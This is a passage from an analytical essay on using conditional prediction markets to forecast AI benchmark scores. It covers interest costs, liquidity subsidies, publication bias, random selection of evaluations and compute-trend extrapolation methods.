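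Each conditional pair has an "if yes" forecast and an "if no" forecast, and only one of them can be scored, since the condition either happens or doesn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* tournament had about 60 pairs over 14 months, so about 60 of its 120 forecasts were bound to go unscored. When the condition is an unusual event, the unscored forecast is usually the "if yes" one, the one people wanted. Metaculus' track record doesn't show how accurate those forecasts are, because it includes "if yes" forecasts only for conditions that happened, and most of those conditions had probably looked fairly likely.

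Metaculus also annuls a question when one of its key assumptions fails. This probably happened to the question about the federal government and 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus instead labels a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts. Forecasters get no score in either case.

### Why unlikely conditions get bad prices

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and its condition has a 5% chance of happening. A trader knows that the contract will be worth 60 cents if the condition happens. Buying it would earn the trader an average of 0.05 × 10 cents, or half a cent. Over a year, the same 50 cents would earn 2 cents in a savings account at 4%, so the trader would earn less by buying the contract, despite being right about the price.

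A buyer locks up the price p, and a seller locks up the rest of the dollar, 1 − p. If V is the contract's expected value when the condition is met, r the interest rate and T the wait in years, then

> buying pays if P(C) × (V − p) > r × T × p
>
> selling pays if P(C) × (p − V) > r × T × (1 − p)

Between these limits lies a range of prices that nobody gains by correcting. Its width is rT ÷ (P(C) + rT). For a contract worth 60 cents, with a one-year wait and 4% interest, the range is:

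| Chance of the condition | Prices nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|
| 40% | 55 to 64 cents |
| 20% | 50 to 67 cents |
| 5% | 33 to 78 cents |
| 1% | 12 to 92 cents |

These figures leave out fees and the cost of research, so the real ranges are wider.

If trading on the example question opened now, the decision on the condition could take until 30 June 2028, almost 19 months away. In the earlier example, a trader who paid 54 cents for a contract worth 59 expected to gain 2 cents, given a 40% chance of the condition. Interest on 54 cents over 19 months would be about 3.4 cents, so that trade is no longer worthwhile. For the same reason, any price from 51 to 65 cents could persist. If the chance of the condition is 10%, the range widens to 36 to 75 cents.

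Traders can sometimes shorten the wait by selling early. If the price of the 50-cent contract rose to 60 cents after a month, the buyer could sell and get the 50 cents back, losing less than a fifth of a cent in interest. The 10-cent profit would still depend on the condition, because an annulment cancels both the purchase and the sale. Selling early also requires someone to buy at 60 cents, and a well-informed buyer has nothing to gain at that price.

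### Interest and shared deposits

An exchange can pay interest while traders wait. Kalshi pays US customers 3.5% a year on cash and open positions if they keep an average of at least $250 in the account. A trader who could get 4% elsewhere then gives up only a quarter of a cent on a 50-cent contract, less than the expected gain of half a cent. For the 5% condition, the range of uncorrected prices shrinks from 33–78 to 55–64. This helps people whose alternative is a savings account, but a professional who can make 10% a year with the same money still gives up 6.5% and would not correct any price between 26 and 83.

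Polymarket has offered 4% on some long-running markets. In March 2026, its list of eligible markets had thirteen entries, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine.

Another remedy is to let one deposit back several bets when only one of them can count. *Quantum Markets* (Yukseloglu and Larbi, 2025) proposes this for choosing between changes to the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. There are more than 700 candidate changes, so a trader with $1 million betting on all of them would have less than $1,500 for each. Under the proposal, a trader who deposits $1 million can trade with the full amount in every market. The exchange reverses all trades except those on the one winning candidate, so the trader can't lose the same money twice.

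The compute bands described earlier would suit this arrangement because the largest model must fall into exactly one of them. Suppose a trader finds a 10-cent error in the price for every band. A single 50-cent deposit now earns an average of 10 cents, compared with 2 cents from a year's interest. A band with a 5% chance contributes only half a cent of that gain, but correcting its price requires no extra money.

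This works only if the conditions exclude each other. One deposit can't cover both "at least 10^27 FLOP" and "at least 10^28 FLOP", since a single large model would satisfy both. Hanson's combined market maker is more flexible. It already tracks a trader's profit in every possible case, so it can require a deposit that covers only the worst one.

### What a subsidy can buy

Traders also need a reason to do research. *Futarchy Liquidity Details*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the profit from correcting a price as

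> expected profit = liquidity × error² × P(C)

where liquidity measures how much people can trade before the price moves. Suppose the chance of the condition falls from 40% to 5%, an eighth of what it was. If the research costs the same, an error has to be √8, or about 2.8, times as large to be worth finding. A sponsor can make up for this with eight times the liquidity. The average cost stays the same, since the sponsor pays out an eighth as often.

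Extra liquidity doesn't solve the problem of waiting, though. In the earlier example of an automated market maker, a trader who moved the forecast from 50% to 60% put up $22.31 and expected to gain about $2 if the condition was met, a return of 9%. Ten times the subsidy multiplies both the stake and the expected gain by ten, so the return is still 9%. If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, the expected return is 0.45%, and no subsidy of this kind will raise it above bank interest. The sponsor would do better to combine a modest subsidy with interest or shared deposits.

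The post advises sponsors to start with almost no liquidity and raise it steadily. The sponsor then pays little for traders to correct the crude opening prices, and anyone who holds back valuable information in the hope of a bigger reward risks another trader using it first. The post also suggests reducing liquidity as the decision becomes clearer, in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of going ahead. At 5%, liquidity would be about a fifth of its level at 50%. This saves money for a company that has nearly made up its mind, but it would be a mistake for an insurer or a regulator, who may care most about the unlikely case.

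Polymarket mainly subsidises trading by paying people to keep offers to buy and sell open. In 2025, an active trader on the site tried to raise $55,000 to fund more of these rewards on AI markets. Polymarket was spending about $17,000 a day on rewards, but only $5 a day went to a market on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader planned to pay $30 a day on each of ten AI markets for six months, and expected this to attract the site's most profitable traders, who ignore markets where they can't trade much. The trader also acknowledged standing to gain from the plan.

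Nothing public suggests that the fund ever started, but it is no longer necessary. Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026) report in *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* that Polymarket has begun letting users sponsor rewards themselves. Apparently by accident, one of the first users to try this put $70,000, more than the whole budget proposed for AI, into a market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027.

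The accident was a useful test of how sponsorship affects trading. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* reports that the amount on offer across the 25 best prices grew fifteenfold, mostly within minutes. The number of people supplying offers rose from 302 to 639 in two days. Before the sponsorship, a trader could have placed a $100,000 bet on Jesus's return only about 4% of the time; afterwards it was always possible. Pushing the price up by one cent cost nearly eight times as much as before.

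Telonex, which sells market data, measured how easy it was to trade, not whether the price was right. Contracts on the return cost around 3 or 4 cents. Someone who bet against it at 96.5 cents in mid-February would make 3.6% by the end of the year, about what a savings account pays. So even if every trader thought the chance was zero, the price could stay at 3 or 4 cents, no matter how many offers the sponsor paid for.

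One advantage of Polymarket's rewards for conditional contracts is that the site pays them daily, whatever happens later, so they can compensate people for waiting. But under the formula in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, an offer earns more the closer it is to the midpoint between current buying and selling prices. If offers qualify up to 3 cents from the midpoint, an offer one cent away earns four times as much as an equally large offer two cents away. Somebody can therefore collect rewards by making offers around a badly wrong price. Better-informed traders would normally take those offers at the supplier's expense, but they may not bother when the condition is unlikely to be met.

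### When the score never appears

Suppose that a model above the threshold is released, and that scores of 30, 50 and 70 are equally likely. The developer publishes only scores of 50 or more. If the exchange refunds all bets when no score is published, the bets stand only at 50 and 70, so the fair price is 60, although the average score is 50. Traders who pay 60 are correctly forecasting the score *if the developer publishes it*, so more trading would only bring the price closer to 60.

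Selection doesn't have to be this strict to matter. Let π(S) be the chance that a score of S becomes public. Then

> price = average of π(S) × S ÷ average of π(S)

Suppose the developer publishes a score of 30 with probability 20%, a score of 50 with probability 60%, and a score of 70 every time. The price is then (6 + 30 + 70) ÷ 1.8, or about 59, which is almost as far off as before. But if every score has the same chance of publication, π cancels out and the price is 50, even if only one result in twenty appears.

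The bias can also go the other way. On a test of cyberattack skill, a developer might prefer to hide the score of 70 and publish the rest, which would give a price of 40.

Paying nothing for a missing score isn't a good alternative to a refund. In the original example, it would give a price of 40 because traders would count the hidden score of 30 as zero. A separate contract on whether a valid score will appear is more useful. If it trades at 67 cents and the refundable contract at 60, about a third of the possible results are missing. The true average must then lie between 40, if all the missing scores are zero, and 73, if all are 100. A reader who is sure that the developer hides only scores below 50 can lower the upper limit to 57.

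The rules for the example question avoid part of the problem by letting the benchmark's organiser test any released model without waiting for the developer to publish anything. But nobody has to run the test, which can cost up to $75,000 per model. An organiser on a tight budget might test only the models that look impressive, which would bias the price just as a developer's secrecy would.

dynomight describes this effect with a blogger who considers appeals from banned commenters. An assistant passes on only those appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. According to dynomight, traders betting on whether an appeal would succeed if the blogger read it would bid even the worst one up to 80%. A reader's comment under the post objects that some traders may know more than the assistant. They would sell cheaply only the appeals they expected to fail, so somebody who bought everything below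 80% could lose the lot. The comment is right that 80% is not a reliable minimum, but the prices would still describe only the appeals that get past the assistant.

### Choosing evaluations by lot

An evaluator that can't test everything should choose what to test at random. In one proposal for judging charitable projects, traders price 100 projects, evaluators examine ten, and only the bets on those ten count. The proposal doesn't specify how to choose the ten, which matters more than how many are chosen.

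For AI, the 100 items could be different tests of one new model. Before trading starts, the evaluator publishes the test setups, the scoring rules and the method for the draw. Traders then price all 100 tests. After trading closes, the evaluator draws ten of them using numbers nobody could have known or influenced, such as the results of the next day's national lottery. It runs those ten tests, publishes every score and settles the bets. The exchange refunds the stakes on the other 90, whose prices remain as forecasts of what the tests would have found.

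Every test has a 10% chance of being selected, regardless of how the model would score on it, so the fair price is still the expected score. At $75,000 a test, the evaluator spends $750,000 instead of $7.5 million.

A 10% chance in a lottery is also easier for traders to accept than a 10% chance of something happening by 2028, because the evaluator can hold the draw as soon as trading closes. If a 50-cent contract is mispriced by 10 cents, a 10% chance that the bet counts gives an expected gain of one cent, while a month's interest on the 50 cents is less than a fifth of a cent.

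The ten results also provide a check on the other 90 prices, but only because the ten tests are drawn at random. Suppose the absolute errors of the ten prices have a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error of the mean is then about 1.8 points, so the average absolute error across all 100 tests is probably between 4 and 12 points.

*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes a forecasting project within SCORE, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The plan was for forecasters to assess about 3,000 published social science claims in monthly rounds, although researchers would try to replicate only about 5% of them. In the opening round, 217 people traded on overall replication rates, even though they were competing for a share of only $4,320, which would not be paid until the replications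 were complete.

Those surveyed expected 49% of the claims to replicate, and the Center for Open Science later reported that about half of the tested claims did. The overall forecast was close, but a set of prices can have the right average and still be wrong about most individual claims. The tested claims may not have been a strictly random sample, because each replication needed a team willing and able to carry it out.

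### Adjusting the stakes

An evaluator might give tests of dangerous skills a 50% chance of selection and all other tests 5%. A trader who finds a 10-cent error in the price of a dangerous-skill test would then expect to gain 5 cents, but only half a cent from the same error in the price of another test. Traders will neglect the other tests, even though people will have to rely most on the prices of those tests.

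The remedy is to multiply the stakes by some number w when a test is selected. The trader's average profit becomes

> expected profit = π × w × (expected score − price)

If w is 1 ÷ π, the first two terms cancel. The exchange then doubles the stakes on the dangerous-skill tests and multiplies the stakes on the others by 20, so a 10-cent error is worth 10 cents on any test.

The adjustment is even more important if the chance of selection depends on something related to the score. Suppose the evaluator gives the model a quick trial first, then favours tests on which it did well. The chances of selection might then be the same as in the publication example:

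| Score | Chance of selection | Stakes multiplied by | Chance × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 70 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

With ordinary stakes, the price would be 59. The multipliers make low scores count for more money, which offsets their counting less often. Each score then has the same influence on a trader's average profit, and the price returns to 50.

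Dividing a joint contract's payout by the probability of the chosen action, as described earlier, is the same correction. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues point out that this correction rewards honesty one trade at a time, so someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead others at first and profit from their mistakes later. They also prove that no payment rule can provide this incentive if any action has zero chance of being chosen. In the original publication example, the developer never reveals a score of 30, so the multiplier for that score would be one divided by zero. Wang and Pfeiffer add that traders don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none of them is zero. The evaluator needs to know them and should record them before the draw.

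dynomight applies the same idea to a selection rule based on the final price. Any case priced above a cut-off always gets an evaluation. The others have one chance in ten, and their stakes are ten times as large, so a bet of $1 against $4 becomes $10 against $40. An evaluator could use this to test every model that traders think may be dangerous, while keeping the prices of the rest honest.

Large multipliers require traders and sponsors to set aside more money. If a test has a 1% chance of selection, a trader who would normally risk 50 cents has to be able to pay $50. For a test with a 5% chance, the sponsor of a market maker whose maximum loss is normally $69 would have to set aside about $1,390, although the average cost would be no higher. The multiplier raises a trader's deposit and possible profit by the same proportion, so it doesn't make waiting for a result more attractive.

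Shared deposits also reduce the money traders must set aside. If the evaluator will draw exactly ten tests out of 100, a trader who bets on all 100 needs to deposit only enough to cover the ten bets that could lose the most. When all the bets are the same size, that is a tenth of the deposit needed to cover every bet.

Random choice is less of a problem for an evaluator than for someone making a policy decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that an organisation choosing its actions at random must sometimes take one that is forecast to be worse. An evaluator choosing tests at random may only have to pay for a test of little interest.

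### Who could run the tests

Epoch AI, METR, ARC Prize or another organisation with its own hidden tasks could start testing released models without special permission. It would need enough access to finish on time, a fixed version of the model, and a guarantee that the developer won't keep the tasks. If the model's weights are downloadable, the evaluator can avoid these difficulties by running a saved copy on its own machines.

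Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. Evaluators embedded in the company, as Anthropic has proposed, could run the tests there. Before the draw, the developer would have to agree that the evaluator may publish every selected score without approval. If the developer can withdraw after seeing which tests were drawn or what the results were, the original bias returns. Tests of dangerous skills may also require a version of the model without its usual refusals, which calls for secure premises and perhaps a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

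The example question would need a small change because it asks for the highest score by any model, and a random selection of models could easily miss the best one. The evaluator could instead list 100 tests of the first model to pass 10^28 FLOP and draw ten at random after the model's release.

The lottery can't make the model's release more likely. If the model has a 40% chance of appearing and each test a 10% chance of selection, a bet has only a 4% chance of standing. With the wait until June 2028, traders couldn't profit by correcting a price anywhere between 23 and 84 cents on a contract worth 59 cents. Letting one deposit cover ten times as many bets would narrow that range back to 51–65 cents. Opening the market only after the model's release would shorten the wait much more, but the laboratory would already have paid for the training run.

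## Comparing the price with a forecast from compute trends

A market price can be far from any sensible forecast when traders have no reason to correct it, so readers need a second estimate to compare it with. Benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute, so a forecaster can get this estimate by fitting a curve to the scores of past models whose compute is known and extending it to 10^28 FLOP.

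### The S-shaped curve

The S-curve that Epoch AI uses to turn ability into a benchmark score also works with the logarithm of compute. It is nearly flat for models too weak for the benchmark, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top:

> score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)), where L = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

L is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of tasks solved to tasks not solved. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b to L.

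Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 30% on a hypothetical benchmark other than benchmark B, and b is 1.5. The log-odds of that score are ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or −0.85. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5, so the log-odds are 0.65 at 10^27 FLOP, a score of about 66%, and 2.15 at 10^28 FLOP, a score of about 90%. The first tenfold increase raises the score by 36 points and the second by 24.

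An error in the compute estimate carries over into the forecast. If outsiders put a model at 10^27 FLOP but the developer used half as much, the log-odds fall by 1.5 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.45, and the predicted score drops from 66% to 55%. Even Epoch AI's "Confident" rating allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which would put the predicted score between 48% and 80%.

The shape of the curve beyond the data is partly a guess. A straight line through 30% and 66% reaches an impossible 102% at 10^28 FLOP. An S-curve through the same two points gives 90% if it levels off at 100%, but 74% if it levels off at 75%, perhaps because a quarter of the tasks are faulty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem with real reinforcement learning data. An S-curve and a straight line both matched the scores over the range of compute used for fitting, then diverged, and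 neither was consistently better at predicting later scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) estimates the ceiling from the data, which is sensible, but early results are weak evidence of where a ceiling lies.

### Predicting general ability first

A new benchmark may have scores for only a few models with known compute. The two-step method addresses this by predicting a general measure of ability from compute, then predicting the benchmark score from that measure. Models with undisclosed compute can still be used to fit the second step.

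Developers often use loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to link compute to a benchmark score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional version, which uses compute to predict the loss on the benchmark's own questions, then uses that loss to predict the score. Outsiders rarely know the loss, so they use an Arena rating or a composite of many benchmarks instead.

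Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind Epoch AI's capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They expected ability to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute among models built in the same way, and estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models. On a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 on average. An S-curve then converts ability into a score on each benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted scores accounted for 81% of the variation in the actual scores.

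A single measure of ability misses what a developer has specialised in. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that one general factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation shared by the benchmarks it studied. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version. At the slope in the earlier ARC-AGI example, a six-point increase can raise a score from 50% to 78%.

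### Six methods and their errors

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of forecasting the best models' scores. They used either training compute or release date to predict the benchmark score directly with an S-curve, or to predict one of two measures of general ability and then the score from that measure. The two measures were the Arena rating and PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models.

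For the two-step methods, the researchers fitted a straight line from compute or date to ability, using only models that had set a new high for their date or compute level. They fitted the S-curve from ability to score on all the models. Developers often train a small model on more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run, so they adjusted the compute figures to the least compute that could have achieved the same loss.

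Their data covered 38 models with Arena ratings and results on six benchmarks, which test skills such as following instructions, mathematics and scientific reasoning. To check the methods, they sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. For the best models, the table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points. This is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

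| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods use the release date instead of compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. This weakens the case for conditioning a market on compute, but compute did better when they predicted the scores of all the models, not just the best ones. In that test, a direct curve had an error of 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using the date. Compute seems more useful for telling models apart, and the date for predicting the best scores. Both tests are small, and some of the forecast periods lasted only two months, so a forecast a year ahead would probably have larger errors.

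For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its Arena rating, and that rating to predict its benchmark score, because most leading developers no longer published compute figures. One of their targets was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix. They ran 17 models on it using a simple agent with a command line, Python and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. They made one forecast for this agent and another for the best setups on public leaderboards. The choice of setup made a large difference at the time, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33% with their agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

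The paper predicted that by early 2026 models would reach 55% with the basic setup and 85% with the best. (These figures are from the introduction, while the abstract gives 54% and 87%.) It also predicted 55% and 66% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering where 1 is the level of a human expert.

### What happened on SWE-bench Verified

The best score in early 2026 was 80.9%, which Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* reported for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still listed it as the record on 23 February. The forecast of 85% was therefore about four points too high, a small error for a method that is typically off by more than nine points.

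The forecast for the basic setup was much too low. *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% in February, 23 points above the forecast. That score used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple agent. It isn't identical to the one Pimpale and colleagues used, and Wizwand is a second-hand source, but a different agent is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even GPT-5 Mini, a small and cheap model, had reached 59.9% on a leaderboard that gives models only a command line, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The two forecasts were 30 points apart, but the two results were only three points apart, so newer models needed far less help from the software around them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,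 might make their forecasts too low.

They also predicted when scores would reach 90%. Their central estimate was March 2026 with the best setup (95% range October 2025 to September 2027) and January 2028 with the basic setup. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% by 1 September 2026, using mini-SWE-agent. Scores reached 90% within the range predicted for the best setup, and at least 16 months before the date predicted for the basic setup.

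A score of 97% is suspicious, though. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Those with serious flaws make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could recite details of some problems or their original solutions, presumably because they had seen them in training. A contract on the score would still have paid 97 cents, but a curve based on general ability cannot predict how much a model will have memorised.

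### Newer forecasts from compute

Researchers have since made the curves more accurate, mostly for models whose training they can observe. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to the scores of thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models at each level of compute exceed once developers have finished refining them, rather than the average score. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next, which was usually three months long.

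On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the S-curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the S-curve missed the target by an average of 2.2 points, only modestly better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. The researchers also tested the curves only at levels of compute they had already seen, but comparison with a market on 10^28 FLOP requires a forecast well beyond those levels.

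Forecasts can be very accurate when one team controls everything. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts a larger model's average score from a series of smaller ones with the same design. At about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, the forecast was 0.3837 and the result was 0.3865. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that predicting loss first may be unnecessary if the ratio of training text to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from a model's scores earlier in training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. For a secret training run, only the developer's staff have the scores this method needs.

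Hard benchmarks suit a long-running market best, but forecasters used to have no trend to extrapolate until some model scored above zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way to forecast earlier. It gives models hints of varying strength and fits one S-shaped curve that predicts scores from both compute and the amount of help. The forecast is the curve's value with no hints. An organiser could publish results with hints for benchmark B before trading starts, so that traders have a trend even if every current model scores zero without them.

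The largest models remain the hardest to forecast because so little about them is public. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 systems and found a compute estimate for only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and for none of those released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Changes to the tests also make forecasting harder. When METR revised its time horizons, a doubling on the old scale corresponded on average to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so joining the two series without adjusting them would show some progress that didn't happen.

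### Why the release date belongs in the condition

The curve in the invented example describes models of the same age. Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so the same compute produces a higher score each year. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year, a 10^27 FLOP model released a year from now should perform like a 3 × 10^27 FLOP model released today. That adds 1.5 × log₁₀ 3, or 0.72, to the log-odds and raises the score from 66% to about 80%.

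Nobody knows the yearly factor well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. Ho and colleagues arrive at about six, though their three Llama generations allow anything from one to fifty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the truth is between two and fifty. The effect on the invented forecast is large:

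| Yearly gain in efficiency | Score of a 10^27 FLOP model a year later |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| 2 times | 75% |
| 3 times | 80% |
| 6 times | 86% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 50 times | 96% |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, gives an even higher figure. That figure measures how quickly developers learn to match an ability that an existing model has, so it is a poor guide to what the largest new model will do.

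A single multiplier for algorithmic progress may not fit models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better algorithms made training about 3,360 times as efficient for the large models of 2023, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient at 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI points out that the underlying experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate for large models is a bold extrapolation.

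The date also matters more for some skills than for others. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the beginning and end of their data, which cover 2022 to 2026. The score rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge.

Mixing models of different ages makes compute look more powerful than it is, because newer models also use compute more efficiently. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase has taken about 17 months. If efficiency tripled each year, it improved nearly fivefold in the same time. A forecaster who fits a curve to scores and raw compute over several years would therefore estimate b at about 2.5 instead of 1.5. For a 10^27 FLOP model released on the same day as the 10^26 FLOP model that scored 30%, the curve would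 predict 84% instead of the correct 66%.

A family of models that one developer released close together gives a cleaner slope. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from ten times as much pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted, or slightly better. But the slope differs between families in Ho and colleagues' data, with Llama 2 gaining about two-thirds more from extra compute than Llama 3.1.

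A market on compute should therefore restrict the model's release date as well as its compute. The example question has a deadline at the end of 2027, but a large model could meet its condition at any time that year. On the invented benchmark, a model trained with the same compute could score 66% if released at the start of the year and 80% if released at the end. A six-month window would cut the difference to about seven points. The window shouldn't be much shorter than six months, because a shorter window makes the condition less likely to be met and gives traders less reason to correct the price. If the exchange offers several bands of compute, they should all have the same window. Otherwise the larger models will tend to come out later, and their prices will include the benefit of better algorithms.

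### What traders can add

Public compute figures leave out much of what determines a model's score. GPT-5, for example, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the stages after pretraining. Yet it scored 0.56 higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, a gain that would require about 28 times as much compute at their average slope. Traders who knew OpenAI's plans could have made money from those who relied on the compute trend.

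Employees also see results long before the public does. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR's estimate of the company's progress was higher than the published one mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. A developer's own series of small training runs could be even more useful, since forecasts based on such runs can be very accurate.

Traders may also know how a developer intends to run its model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* says that the model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best SWE-bench Verified score at medium effort with 76% fewer output tokens, and exceeded that score by 4.3 points at its highest effort. The surrounding software can affect scores more. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models consistently scored higher with OpenAI's own coding tool than with a bare command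 line, and the gap ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. The rules for the example question limit these effects by fixing the budget and tools, but a developer still decides which version of its model to release and when.

Market prices can also respond to a change in trend faster than a fitted curve. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models spread so quickly. A trader could have raised a bid as soon as the first of those models came out, while the curve would have needed several more data points to reflect the change.

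### When to doubt the price

A gap between the price and the trend forecast is a disagreement only if both refer to the same quantity, with the same test setup and release date. The example contract pays on the highest score by any model, whatever its size, so its price should be at least as high as a forecast for the large model alone. The price is also less sensitive to compute, because a smaller rival may already hold the top score. In the earlier table of invented prices, the expected score rises from 42 to 57 for a tenfold increase in compute, which adds only 0.6 to the log-odds. That small rise can be consistent with a much steeper curve for individual models.

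If a gap remains, converting it into effective compute makes it easier to judge. Suppose the trend forecast for a 10^27 FLOP model a year from now is 80%, and the contract trades at 55 cents. On the invented curve, that price implies a model with a sixth of the effective compute. This would be right if the developer had used only half the estimated compute and algorithms hadn't improved at all, which is pessimistic but possible. A price of 30 cents implies a thirtieth of the effective compute, which is hard to explain with any ordinary reason. A price of 95 cents implies about 11 times as much, or a 34-fold gain in efficiency over the year instead of a threefold one, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

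A gap of less than about ten points between the price and the trend forecast doesn't mean much, since the best methods in the back-tests had errors of that size. How to interpret a larger gap depends on whether anyone could have profited by closing it. That may not have been possible if the condition is unlikely and the wait is long, in which case the trend is probably the better forecast. If the condition is likely and people have bet heavily, the gap is a good reason to look for something the trend doesn't reflect, such as a new training method.

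A sponsor can make these gaps easier to interpret by setting the automated market maker's opening prices to the probabilities from the trend forecast. The price then moves away from the forecast only if somebody risks money on the difference.

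## What a price difference says about the effect of compute

In the invented prices used so far, traders expect a top score of 59 if a model above 10^28 FLOP comes out by the end of 2027, and 44 if none does. These two futures may differ in more than the size of the largest model, so the 15-point gap may not equal what a laboratory would gain by training such a model. To estimate that gain, the laboratory needs to compare the score it would get with the large run to the score it would get without it.

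Statisticians write E[S | large] for the expected score given that a developer makes the large run, and E[S | do(large)] for the expected score if somebody made the developer do it, whatever it would otherwise have chosen. A refundable contract prices the first quantity, but a laboratory deciding what to spend needs the second.

Suppose traders are betting on the next model from a single developer, and nobody will use the prices to decide anything. The developer is equally likely to be strong or weak. It knows which, but the traders don't.

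| | Score with a small run | Score with a large run | Chance of choosing the large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong laboratory | 60 | 70 | 80% |
| Weak laboratory | 40 | 50 | 20% |

The large run adds 10 points in either case. If the developer chooses it, there is an 80% chance that the developer is strong, and if it chooses the small run, only a 20% chance. The fair prices are therefore

> if large: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66
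>
> if small: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44

The gap is 22 points, more than twice the 10-point effect of the large run. The other 12 points arise because the developer's choice of size is evidence of whether it is a strong laboratory. A strong laboratory scores 20 points more than a weak one at the same size, and the developer is 60 percentage points more likely to be strong if it goes large than if it doesn't, which adds 60% of 20 points to the gap. If somebody else imposed the size, it would not be evidence of the developer's strength, and the expected scores would be 60 with the large run and 50 without it.

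The traders all know the table and have made no mistake, so more traders or more money would only keep the prices at 66 and 44. A weak laboratory that hoped to score 66 by paying for a large run would score 50.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose strong laboratories prefer small, cheap models, so only 20% of them choose the large run, while 80% of weak laboratories choose it to catch up. The price would then be 54 for a large run and 56 for a small one. A reader who took this difference as the effect of compute would wrongly conclude that extra compute makes models slightly worse.

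### How the developers of large models differ

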